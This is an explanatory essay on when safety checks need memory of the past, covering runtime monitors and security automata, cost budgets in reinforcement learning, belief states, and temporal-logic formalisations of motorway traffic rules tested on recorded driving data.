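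Boeing's actual limit compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first activated, and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the difference reaches a set value. The software therefore has to store one earlier position, a simple case of what reinforcement learning researchers call state augmentation. A fixed floor on the position would be simpler, but the correct trim depends on how the aircraft is loaded, so the same floor could be too strict on one flight and too lax on another. The stored position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold.

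The FAA does not expect the position limit to come into use, because the other changes should act first. But those changes all depend on angle-of-attack readings. The limit covers that shared weakness because it relies on the stabilizer's position, which is measured separately.

### When the thing that adds up is risk

Limits on the probability of harm have the same weakness. Suppose each action carries a probability *p* of causing harm. The chance that one action causes none is 1 − *p*. If the actions are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one harm is

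1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Risk per action | 20 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a check allows any action with a risk of up to 0.1%, a machine that takes 1,000 actions at that limit is more likely than not to cause harm. To keep the total risk at 1%, the limit per action would have to be about a hundred times lower.

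Actions are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chances for the next. If they aren't independent, the formula can be very inaccurate. For example, if one hidden fault decides every outcome, then either all the actions cause harm or none do, and the chance of any harm stays at *p* however many actions there are. Whether or not the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed *n* × *p*.

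MCAS was close to the case of the single hidden fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a false command has a probability of one in a thousand. If 20 such commands were independent, the chance of all 20 occurring would be one in 10<sup>60</sup>, which an engineer could reasonably ignore. If one bad sensor causes all 20, the chance is still one in a thousand.

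## When does a safety judgement need memory, and when is the present enough?

A safety judgement needs memory when two different pasts can lead to the same observation, but the same action is safe after one and unsafe after the other. Otherwise, a single-step check is enough. Both claims have short proofs. They explain why some of the 737 MAX fixes had to store something about earlier commands, while a fixed floor on the stabilizer's position would not have needed to.

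### Two histories with the same ending

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses what monitors can enforce. One of its examples is a rule that forbids a program downloaded from the internet from sending a message once it has read a file, because the message could leak the file's contents. Suppose one program does some arithmetic and then tries to send a message, while another reads a file before doing the same. Sending is safe only for the first program, but a monitor that sees only the next step cannot tell the two apart.

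The general proof takes four steps:

1. Two histories end in the same observation, and the system proposes the same action after each. The action is safe after the first history and unsafe after the second.
2. A memoryless check reads only the observation and the action, so it receives the same input both times.
3. The same input produces the same verdict.
4. If the verdict is "approve", the check admits a hazard after the second history. If the verdict is "reject", the check blocks a safe action after the first.

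The proof doesn't depend on how the check works, so a large neural network does no better than a one-line rule. Randomness doesn't help either. If the check approves with probability *q*, it allows the hazard with probability *q* after one history and blocks the safe action with probability 1 − *q* after the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A check that reads only the last ten steps still fails if the program reads a file, takes ten harmless steps and then sends a message, because it can no longer see the file read.

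Now suppose no such pair of histories exists. Then, for each observation and action, the action is either safe after every history that ends in that observation or unsafe after all of them. An engineer could in principle record the correct verdict for each combination in a table, which would be a single-step check that is always correct.

A check without memory can also be safe if it is strict enough. It could forbid all messages, which would also enforce a rule that forbids only some of them. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a rule that permits nothing. Memory lets a check permit an action after histories that make it safe and forbid it after others. This may add little if the action is only a convenience, but it matters more if the program needs the action, as a mail program needs to send messages.

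### What counts as a violation

The proof assumed that an action is clearly safe or unsafe after a given history. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this precise for a large class of rules. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state for ever if the run stops, and a rule as the set of runs it permits. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo the violation.

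In symbols, let *P* be the set of permitted runs, σ a run, and σ<sub>*i*</sub> its first *i* states. *P* is a safety property if, for every σ that is not in *P*,

there is some *i* such that σ<sub>*i*</sub> followed by β is not in *P*, whatever the continuation β

Computer scientists call such a σ<sub>*i*</sub> a bad prefix. Under the file rule, a history with a file read followed by a message is a bad prefix, because nothing the program does later can unsend the message. An action is unsafe after a history if adding it to that history creates a bad prefix.

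Some rules have no bad prefixes. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" can still be satisfied however long a customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider call these liveness properties. Adding a deadline to the example makes it a safety property, since nothing that happens later can undo a missed deadline. They also proved that every rule of this general kind combines a safety property with a liveness property, though either part may be trivial.

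A monitor needs memory to check some safety properties but not others. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, gives "no division by 0" as a rule that a monitor can check from the current state alone. He also gives a rule that depends on the past, which is that anyone who uses a resource must have authenticated earlier. He shows that safety properties are exactly the rules that require the history so far to meet some condition at every moment. A condition on the present state is the special case in which only the last entry in that history matters.

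The continuation β in this definition can be any sequence of states, even a physically impossible one. A car sliding on ice towards a red light has not yet produced a bad prefix, even if it can no longer stop in time, because β could be a sequence in which it stops instantly. So a bad prefix occurs only when the violation itself does, which may be well after the violation became unavoidable.

Other hazards fall outside the definition because they don't depend on one run alone. Schneider explains that whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. No record of a single run contains that information. The ban on messages after a file read is a stricter substitute that prevents leaks by this route but also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

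### How much memory a rule needs

A monitor rarely needs the whole history. It can treat two histories alike if, for every continuation, the rule either permits both of the resulting histories or forbids both. Grouping histories this way shows how much the monitor has to remember.

Roşu describes a one-time access key that a client must activate, may use at most once, and then closes. The rule permits only five histories, including unfinished runs: no events yet; activate; activate, use; activate, close; and activate, use, close. The table groups all possible histories and shows which group each next event leads to.

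| Group | Histories in the group | After "activate" | After "use" | After "close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Nothing yet | Unused | Violated | Violated |
| Unused | Activate | Violated | Used | Closed |
| Used | Activate, use | Violated | Violated | Closed |
| Closed | Activate, close; activate, use, close | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Everything else | Violated | Violated | Violated |

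The two histories that end in "close" belong in the same group because the rule permits nothing after either. "Unused" and "Used" must stay separate because "use" is acceptable after only one of them.

Five memory settings are enough for this rule, because the current group and the next event determine the next group. Four are too few, because two histories from different groups would then leave the monitor with the same memory. Some continuation would be acceptable after one history but not the other, and the monitor would give the same verdict on both. This is the earlier proof with the monitor's memory in place of the observation, and the general result is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A monitor that halts the system at the first violation can drop the last group, which leaves four groups, or two bits of memory.

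If the client may use the key any number of times before closing it, the rule permits infinitely many histories, but the number of groups falls from five to four because "Unused" and "Used" merge. The memory a rule requires depends on how many differences in the past still matter, so a more permissive rule can require less memory.

Some rules have no finite limit on the number of groups. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes a system that receives whole numbers and outputs the average of all those received so far. One version stores the full list, and another produces the same outputs by storing only the sum and the count. Storing the average alone would not be enough. The average is 3 after one input of 3 and also after two, but if the next input is 0, the new averages are 1.5 and 2. The sum and count take much less space than the list, but they can still grow without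 limit. Schneider gives a safety property with the same difficulty, which requires a variable to equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step. He saw no reason to expect that security rules in real systems would need more than modest storage.

### Making the past part of the present

Any safety property can be checked from the present state alone if that state includes a suitable record of the past. The simplest record keeps everything. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) define a history variable as an extra state component that records past information without affecting the rest of the system's behaviour. They wanted to prove that one description of a system correctly implements another, and described history variables as already well known.

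Abadi and Lamport's definition of a history variable has two main requirements. Each step of the enlarged system must match a step of the original system or leave the original part unchanged. Every step that was possible in the original must also remain possible, whatever the history variable contains. They prove that adding a variable that meets their conditions does not change the system's visible behaviour. One of their later proofs uses a variable that stores the entire past.

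With such a variable, a short argument turns a safety property into a single-step test:

1. Start with an empty record, and add each state and action to it as the system runs.
2. Before each action, test whether the record followed by that action is a bad prefix. The test reads only the current record and the proposed action.
3. If a run is about to break the rule, some action will complete its first bad prefix, and the test rejects that action. If a run never breaks the rule, none of its prefixes is bad, so the test rejects nothing.

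This is state augmentation with the whole history as the added record. In practice, the record can be just the group that the history belongs to. Schneider's security automaton works this way. For the file rule, it has two internal states, "no file read" and "file read". The monitor passes each step to the automaton before the program takes it. If the automaton has a move for that step, the program goes ahead and the automaton updates its state. If not, the monitor stops the program. The automaton has a move for sending a message from "no file read" but not from "file read", so it distinguishes the two programs that the memoryless check could not.

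The third step of the argument assumes that an action completes the violation. If an outside event completes it instead, the monitor can detect the violation but may be unable to prevent it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, but halting the program does not stop the clock, so the monitor cannot enforce the rule. If the wait is measured in program steps instead of seconds, halting the program also stops the count, and the monitor can enforce the rule.

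Even a monitor that stores enough information may be unable to compute the verdict. Roşu proves that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard. For a contrived example, suppose all computer programs are numbered, and a client may close a key after exactly *n* uses only if program *n* eventually finishes running. The monitor only has to remember *n*, but to judge a request to close the key, it must determine whether program *n* finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

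### A budget that holds at every moment

Cost budgets show what ignoring the past can cost a system that is trying to achieve something. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that earn rewards and incur costs as they act. An anytime constraint requires the total cost to stay within a budget *B* at every step *k*, with certainty:

*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ *B* for every *k*, with probability 1

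With fuel, for example, the budget is the tank's capacity, each road uses some of it, and refuelling counts as negative consumption. A driver can run out halfway even if the average amount used is acceptable.

McMahan and Zhu prove that policies which ignore past costs can be arbitrarily bad, using an example with one state, two actions and two steps. The budget is 10. At the first step, the agent incurs a cost of 10 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it does. At the second step, it can act, for a cost of 10 and a reward of 100, or wait, for no cost and no reward. Because there is only one state, the state doesn't show which cost the agent incurred at the first step.

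| What the agent does at the second step | Average reward | Average total cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only if the first cost was 0 | 50 | 10 | None |
| Always waits | 0 | 5 | None |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 10 | 1 in 4 |
| Always acts | 100 | 15 | 1 in 2 |

An agent that remembers the first cost acts in half of all runs and never exceeds the cost limit. If an agent that doesn't remember it acts with probability *p*, its total cost reaches 20 with probability *p*/2, because the first cost is 10 half the time. The anytime constraint allows no chance of that, so *p* must be zero and the agent earns nothing. If the reward for acting is 1,000,000 instead of 100, memory raises the average reward by 500,000 per run. This gap grows in proportion to the reward, so it has no upper limit.

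When a budget of 10 only has to hold on average, tossing a coin meets it exactly and earns as much as the agent with memory. Such a budget can't distinguish between the two, even though the agent with memory spends exactly 10 in every run, while the coin-tosser spends nothing in a quarter of runs and 20 in another quarter.

Lowering the average budget is a poor fix. To stop the coin-tosser from ever overspending, the designer would have to lower the budget to 5. The first step already uses that much on average, so the agent would always wait. McMahan and Zhu point out a different flaw in limiting the probability of overspending. Once a run has exceeded the budget, further spending no longer counts against the limit, so the agent has no reason to limit it.

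McMahan and Zhu add the total cost so far to the state. In the example, the single state becomes two after the first step, one with a total of 0 and one with a total of 10. The agent may take an action only if the current total plus the highest cost the action could incur stays within the budget. They prove that the best policy based on the state and the total is as good as any policy that uses the complete history. The order of earlier costs makes no difference, so the agent can treat histories that lead to the same state at the same step with the same total as equivalent.

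Even with the enlarged state, the agent still has to look ahead. A car may have enough fuel for the next road but not enough to reach a filling station after it. That road would pass a test of each action against the current total, so the planning method has to check later steps too. This kind of dead end cannot occur if the agent always has some action that adds nothing to the total.

Finding the best policy can be very slow. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Each step offers one item to take or leave, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The difficulty comes from the number of possible totals. Thirty items with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can produce more than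 a billion different totals. But with a £50 budget and costs in whole pounds, each original state has at most 51 totals to consider. Their exact method is efficient when costs have few digits. For other cases, they offer approximations that may overspend by a small, chosen margin.

### Was the state badly chosen?

Someone could object that a check needs the past only when the designer has left something out of the state, and that the remedy is a better description of the present.

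The objection is mathematically correct, because adding a history variable to the state can always make the present sufficient. It is often good engineering advice too, because a sensor such as the railway's track circuit can replace the memory when the past has left a physical trace. With such a sensor, a wrong reading yesterday doesn't make today's reading wrong.

The objection is about the state, but a check receives an observation. Calling the state incomplete identifies the fault without supplying the missing information. In Tempe, however the state was defined, the software would have needed a second stored position or a sensor that measures sideways movement to determine how fast the woman was crossing.

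Some rules cannot be checked with a sensor. Suppose two people sit at identical computers, and only one of them has entered a password. If the computer kept no record of the login, the present situation may not reveal which person it was. Permissions, promises and monthly spending limits are similar because they depend on what happened, whether or not it had a lasting effect on the world. Any adequate state for such a rule contains a record of the past, so choosing a better state means adding memory.

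The objection tends to hide how much the choice of record matters in practice. Putting the complete history into the state makes the Markov property true automatically, but it suits a program that learns by trial and error poorly. Such a program learns about a state by returning to it, and a complete history never recurs within a run. With ten possible observations there are 10<sup>20</sup> histories of 20 steps, so few would recur between runs either. If the state instead records a total, or which of a few groups the history belongs to, the program can apply what it learned from one history to many others.

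### When the state is hidden

Engineers may know exactly which state matters and still be unable to observe it. This is partial observability. A system can respond by keeping a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state in light of the whole history. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each observation:

new probability of a state ∝ probability of the observation in that state × probability of the state just before the observation

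The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the system then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The system calculates the last factor from the previous belief and the latest action. If the model behind the calculation is right, the belief contains everything in the history that bears on the current state, so the system can discard each observation after using it.

Suppose a robot may start work only when its room is empty. A motion sensor detects a person in the room four times out of five and never gives a false alarm. In one history, nobody knows whether someone is inside, so the probability that someone is there starts at 50%. In another, a camera recorded someone entering, so the probability starts at 99%. If anyone inside stays there and the sensor's misses are independent, the probability changes as follows.

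| "No motion" readings in a row | Nothing known at first | Camera saw someone enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 17% | 95% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 44% |

The third reading is identical in both histories, but starting the robot is far more dangerous in the second. A check on the belief, such as "start only if the probability of a person is below 1%", can account for this difference, while a check on the current sensor reading alone cannot. The belief check is a single-step test of an enlarged state, as with a budget, but the added information is a set of probabilities instead of a total.

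A check based on beliefs can limit the chance of harm without ruling it out. Even with a 1% threshold, the remaining risk adds up over many starts. A stricter system could track every state that remains possible and approve an action only if it is safe in all of them. In this example, those states would include a person in the room however many times the sensor reported no motion, so the robot would not start until someone inspected the room.

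A belief can also be badly wrong if it assumes that sensor readings are independent. If the sensor misses people because they are standing behind a cabinet, the second and third readings add no information to the first, and the probabilities stay at 17% and 95%. A system that wrongly treats the readings as independent would calculate a 0.8% chance that a person is inside and start the robot, when the real chance is about 17%.

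### When the record is wrong

A check that uses a stored record depends on every earlier input as well as the current one. In the budget example, suppose the agent's log misses 1% of first costs of 10. When it does, the agent acts as if it has spent nothing and reaches a total of 20. This happens in 0.5% of all runs. Under the blanket ban, the agent always waits and earns nothing, but it never overspends, so memory has introduced a failure that the ban did not have.

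Errors in a record can also outlast their cause. A single-step check may recover from a bad sensor reading as soon as the next correct one arrives. But if Schneider's automaton fails to register a file read, it stays in the "no file read" state and keeps approving messages until it registers another read. If it registers a read that never happened, it moves to "file read" and blocks every message for the rest of the run, because no transition leads back.

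Schneider therefore requires that the monitor's input be correct and complete, and that the program be unable to alter the automaton's state. Completeness is hard to achieve because a large system may offer many ways to read a file or send a message, some of them obscure, and the monitor's definitions have to cover them all. If a program reads a file in a way the monitor does not recognise, the record afterwards is the same as if the program had read nothing. The check then has the same problem as the memoryless one, because it gets the same input after a safe history as after an unsafe one.

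Railway staff can correct an axle counter if they have independent evidence that the track is empty. A login or a file read may leave no comparable evidence to inspect, so a rule that depends on one of these events has to rely on the system to record it accurately and protect that record.

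## How can a safety rule about the past be written exactly?

A monitor can keep the right record only if someone has stated exactly which part of the past matters. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and time with terms such as "always", "until" and "once in the past".

Under German traffic law, for example, drivers must as a rule stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop even if it brakes suddenly (translated in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, 2022). A single-step check could test this from the gap and the two vehicles' speeds. But when another car cuts in, the driver behind it can lose the safe distance through no fault of their own, and braking hard to restore the gap at once could endanger the traffic following them. A fair rule therefore has to depend on whether another car has just cut in.

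### The cut-in rule

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote such a rule for autonomous cars on German motorways. The car under judgement, which they call the ego vehicle, must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane. If a cut-in makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time *t*c to recover, counted from the start of the cut-in. Their tests set *t*c to three seconds. As a formula, the rule is:

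G( in_same_lane(ego, other) ∧ in_front_of(ego, other) ∧ ¬O<sub>[0,*t*c]</sub>( cut_in(other, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(other, ego)) ) ⟹ keeps_safe_distance(ego, other) )

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⟹ means "if … then". G stands for "always", O for "once" and P for "previously". Read aloud, the formula becomes:

*At every moment, if the other vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane and ahead of it, and no cut-in by that vehicle began within the last* t*c seconds, then the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from it.*

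The word "began" comes from the expression cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in), which is true when the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not doing so one step earlier. Without P(¬cut_in), the exemption would restart at every step of the cut-in. If the other driver took four seconds to change lanes, the exemption would last about seven seconds instead of three.

The names in the formula, such as cut_in, stand for yes-or-no tests that other software runs. For example, a vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the ego vehicle's lane and is heading towards it. Temporal logic only combines the answers, so a correct formula can still give the wrong verdict if one of these tests is wrong.

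### Operators for the future and the past

Temporal logic has four common operators for the future and four for the past. In the table, A and B stand for any statements that are true or false at each step.

| Operator | Letter | True at the current step if |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G | A holds now and at every later step |
| Eventually | F | A holds now or at some later step |
| Next | X | A holds at the next step |
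| A until B | U | B holds now or at some later step, and A holds at every step before then |
| Historically | H | A holds now and held at every earlier step |
| Once | O | A holds now or held at some earlier step |
| Previously | P | A held one step ago |
| A since B | S | B holds now or held at some earlier step, and A has held at every step after that |

Some of these operators are shorthand for others. "Always A" means the same as "not eventually not A", and "historically A" means the same as "not once not A". The exemption in the cut-in rule could therefore use "historically" instead of "once" and read "for the last three seconds, no cut-in has begun".

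"Next" and "until" are useful for describing a manoeuvre as a sequence. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe a car that passes another on the left like this:

behind ∧ X(behind U left U in_front)

A car overtaking on the left starts behind the other vehicle, stays behind until it is to the left, and stays to the left until it is in front. Replacing "left" with "right" gives a description of overtaking on the right, which German law usually forbids on motorways.

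"Until" differs slightly from its everyday meaning. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, point out that "A until B" is already true if B holds now, even if A has never held. "Since" works the same way in reverse. In symbols, A S B holds at step *n* if

there is some *m* ≤ *n* such that B holds at *m*, and A holds at every *k* with *m* < *k* ≤ *n*

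Some papers leave the current step out. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), for example, *m* must be strictly earlier than *n*, and A only has to hold between them. Papers also use different letters for the operators. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) writes Y for "previously" and P for "once". Copying a formula from one paper into software that follows another can therefore change its meaning, even if the formula's text stays the same.

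None of the operators in the table measures time. Metric temporal logic does so by attaching a time interval to an operator. For example, O<sub>[0,3]</sub> means "at some moment in the last three seconds". For operators about the future, the interval counts forward from now. Reimann and colleagues give the example G<sub>[2,3]</sub>(*v* > 5), which requires the value *v* to stay above 5 from two to three seconds from now.

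### Seven steps on the motorway

A trace is a recorded sequence of steps, each listing which facts hold at that step. In the invented trace below, each step is one second and the exemption lasts three seconds. Whether the ego car keeps a safe distance is given as yes or no.

| Step | Other car | Gap | Does a cut-in begin? | Did one begin in the last 3 s? | Safe distance kept? | Rule at this step |
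|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the next lane | – | No | No | – | Met |
| 1 | Crossing the line | 18 m | Yes | Yes | No | Met |
| 2 | Crossing the line | 20 m | No | Yes | No | Met |
| 3 | Ahead in the lane | 22 m | No | Yes | No | Met |
| 4 | Ahead in the lane | 23 m | No | Yes | No | **Met** |
| 5 | Ahead in the lane | 23 m | No | No | No | **Broken** |
| 6 | Ahead in the lane | 25 m | No | No | Yes | Met |

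At steps 4 and 5, the other car is in the same place and the gap is 23 metres, which is less than the safe distance. The rule allows this at step 4, three seconds after the cut-in began, but forbids it at step 5, a second later. If the speeds are also the same, no single-step check can get both steps right.

The rule is met at step 0 because the other car is not yet in the lane, and an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. "Always" requires the rule to be met at all seven steps, so the violation at step 5 makes the whole formula false, even though the driver restores the gap at step 6.

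Writing the rule exactly also shows what it permits. The driver could spend the three seconds speeding up towards the other car without breaking it. A driver who recovered the gap after one second could also lose it again a second later. "Since" can close the second loophole by granting the exemption only if the gap has been too short ever since the cut-in began:

¬keeps_safe_distance S<sub>[0,3]</sub> (cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in))

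Once the driver has recovered the gap, this expression is false and the ordinary rule applies again.

An engineer could also write the rule with an operator that looks ahead, so that whenever a cut-in begins, the ego car must have a safe distance at some point within the next three seconds. This rule is not equivalent to the original. A driver who recovered the gap at step 5 would satisfy the original formula, which still exempts step 4, but would miss the new formula's deadline at step 4. The new formula also allows the driver to lose the gap again after recovering it. And it delays the verdict, because nobody can tell at step 1 whether the driver will recover in time.

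### When the recording starts or stops

Much of temporal logic theory assumes that a run never ends, but a recording has a first and a last step. Maierhofer and colleagues interpret their formulas on finite traces, so "always" means "until the end of the recording", and "eventually" fails if the event has not happened by then.

This can be unfair to a driver. If the recording above had stopped at step 2, the forward-looking version of the rule would count as broken, although the driver still had two seconds to recover. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* describes weak versions of some operators for such cases. For example, "weak next" is true at the last step, where ordinary "next" is false because no next step exists.

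The original cut-in rule instead runs into trouble at the start of a recording. If the other car is already crossing the line at step 0, there is no earlier step to check. If "previously" counts as false there, the formula never detects the start of the cut-in and the driver gets no exemption. "Weak previously" would start the exemption at step 0. Neither version helps if the recording begins a second after the cut-in ended, because the trace doesn't show the cut-in at all. The recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues used were each only several seconds long, so missed cut-ins may have added some false violations to their results.

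### By how much is a rule met or broken?

A yes-or-no verdict treats a gap that is ten centimetres too short the same as one ten metres too short. Signal temporal logic, which works directly with measured quantities such as speeds and distances, can also give a rule a robustness value. This is the margin by which the rule is met or, if the value is negative, broken.

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, build the value from basic tests, each of which gives a distance from its threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over all the steps, and "eventually" takes the largest. A fact that is either true or false counts as +∞ if true and −∞ if false.

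Suppose the safe distance in the seven-step trace is 24 metres throughout. The margin at each step is the gap minus 24, which gives −6, −4, −2, −1, −1 and +1 metres for steps 1 to 6. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of −A and B. At step 0 and during the exemption, A is false, which makes the value +∞ however short the gap is. From step 5 onwards, A is true and the value is just the margin. The robustness of the whole rule is therefore

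min(+∞, +∞, +∞, +∞, +∞, −1, +1) = −1 metre

Without the exemption, the result would be −6 metres, from the moment the other car crossed the line.

Because "always" keeps only the worst step, a driver who is one metre too close for a second gets the same value as one who is one metre too close for an hour. If a rule covers both distances and accelerations, the minimum may also compare a shortfall in metres with one in metres per second squared. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that some units may then influence the result more than others, so their tool reports which test produced the final value, and when.

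### Which distance was still safe?

In the cut-in rule, the past determines whether a driver is exempt, but it can also determine what a driver has to do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, and should be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. The rules aren't meant to guarantee that the car is never in an accident, because a car surrounded by others can't prevent one of them from hitting it.

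RSS defines one safe distance along the road and another across it. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only when they are closer than both safe distances. A car alongside in the next lane is too close along the road but may be far enough away sideways. A car in the same lane is too close sideways, but this is not dangerous if it is far enough ahead.

When danger begins, the required response depends on which distance was still safe just before.

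| Just before the danger | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe along the road, unsafe across it | A car closes in on another in its lane | The car behind brakes |
| Unsafe along the road, safe across it | Two cars side by side drift together | Both stop moving towards each other |

Suppose a car is a few metres ahead of the ego car and half over the lane line, and both the longitudinal and lateral distances between them are too short. The ego car may have come up behind it, or the two may have been side by side and drifted together. Either past can lead to the same positions and speeds, so a monitor has to store which distance became unsafe last.

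Hekmatnejad and colleagues write the first row of the table as a formula with "next", which compares two neighbouring steps:

G( safe_along ∧ ¬safe_across ∧ X(¬safe_along ∧ ¬safe_across) ⟹ X(braking response) )

The braking response has two stages. During a short response time, the car behind may still accelerate, but no faster than a set rate. It must then brake at no less than a set rate until the situation is safe again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind these rules, explains that no car could follow the required strategy if it had to respond instantly. A monitor therefore also has to remember when the danger began.

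Translating the definitions into logic exposed two cases that the original text had left open. The first is when both distances become unsafe at the same time. This almost never happens in continuous time, but both distances can become unsafe between two samples a tenth of a second apart, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues saw this often. Their formula accepts either response in that case. The second is when a recording begins with both distances already too short, so it doesn't show which was safe last. They added a formula for this case, which also accepts either response.

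One example comes from real motorway traffic. A car changed lanes in front of another. The distance between them across the road was already unsafe, and 5.8 seconds into the recording the distance along the road became unsafe too. With a response time of half a second, the car behind had to be braking at 4 m/s² or more from 6.3 seconds, but it never did. The robustness value was −7.00, which the tool traced to the braking test at 6.4 seconds. Since the required braking was 4 m/s², a shortfall of 7 m/s² implies that the car was accelerating at about 3 m/s².

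### Checking the rules on recorded traffic

Several groups have run such formulas on recordings of human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from recordings of German motorways. Only 63% kept the safe-distance rule throughout, about 78% kept to the speed limits as formalised, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. The safe-distance rule assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and almost equal braking, so a car at 108 km/h had to stay only about 11 metres behind another at the same speed.

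Other studies found fewer violations, but they counted different things.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | Vehicles that broke the safe-distance rule at any time | 37% |
| Esterle and colleagues | Share of time without a safe distance, at one merge in Germany and one in China | About 8% and 4% |
| *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* | Average degree to which drivers bent the safe-distance rule | About 10% |
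| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | Monitored trajectories that broke the RSS response rule | 5.9%, or 12.3% with recordings that began in danger |

The first two results are consistent because a driver who is too close for one second in twelve breaks the rule about 8% of the time but still counts as a violator. The last row shows how much a missing past can matter, since more than half of the violations Hekmatnejad and colleagues found came from the formula for recordings that were already dangerous at the first step.

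The assumptions built into the tests matter at least as much as the logic. In one busy scene, Hekmatnejad and colleagues varied the response time and how hard cars were assumed to accelerate and brake. Under the mildest assumptions, other cars accelerated and braked less, and the responding car braked harder.

| Response time | Violations, mild assumptions | Violations, standard assumptions | Violations, harsh assumptions |
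|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 20 | 90 | 261 |
| 0.5 s | 33 | 204 | 583 |
| 2 s | 435 | 606 | 902 |

The same drivers on the same road committed from 20 to 902 violations. One run of the monitor took 21 milliseconds on average on an ordinary laptop processor, fast enough not to be an obstacle.

These tests show that software can apply the rules to real traffic, but they are weaker evidence that the formulas are right. If a third of drivers break a formula, they may be driving illegally, or the formula may be stricter than the law. Finding out which would require an independent legal verdict on each case. Esterle and colleagues used their recordings to find and correct mistakes in the basic tests, and left the search for false alarms and missed violations to later work.

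Testing formulas on recordings is a good way to expose gross errors. Reimann and colleagues wrote formulas for the dangerous motorway situations listed in an international standard, such as a sudden cut-in. Their early versions did not require the scene to start safely, and most of the formulas were trivially true on some recordings. After the researchers added that condition, the formulas detected nearly all the disturbances in their data.

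### From law to logic

Maierhofer and colleagues divide the work into four steps. They collect the relevant rules from statutes, court decisions and legal advice, and restate each one precisely in ordinary language. They then define the basic tests and combine them into a formula. The restatement matters because lawyers can check it without knowing formal logic.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a rule means before writing it as a formula. Legislators leave traffic law imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. A court set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other. The law doesn't define overtaking either. Some researchers had taken it to include returning to the original lane, but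 courts have ruled that passing the other vehicle is enough. The three seconds in the cut-in rule were also the researchers' choice, and a different value would turn some legal gaps into violations.

Exceptions are easier to handle because each one can be written as a "not" in the "if" part of a formula, as the cut-in exemption is. This works only if someone has found all the exceptions and knows how they interact. Esterle and colleagues found two motorway rules that conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time. The law does not state whether the second rule is an exception to the first, so the conflict can't be settled by logic.

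### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand requires people who know both logic and the subject, so researchers have tried to automate the translation from natural language. Language models are now the most common method and do better than earlier neural translators on shared tests, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

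*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) was an early attempt to translate traffic law into logic, using a set of 50 rules. GPT-4 translated 73% of them correctly when its instructions included two examples worked out step by step, and 44% when the examples gave only the answers. The most common error was using the wrong logical connective. For instance, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or" in logic, because a car can't be at both at once.

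One of the two worked examples shows how easily a meaning can slip. The rule is that a driver who wants to overtake should signal for *t* seconds beforehand. The formula given for it is

G( overtake ⟹ P<sub>[0,*t*]</sub> turn_signal )

Manas and colleagues define P here as "at some past moment within the interval", so a single flash of the indicator would satisfy the formula. To require a signal that lasts the full *t* seconds, the formula would need the operator "historically" instead.

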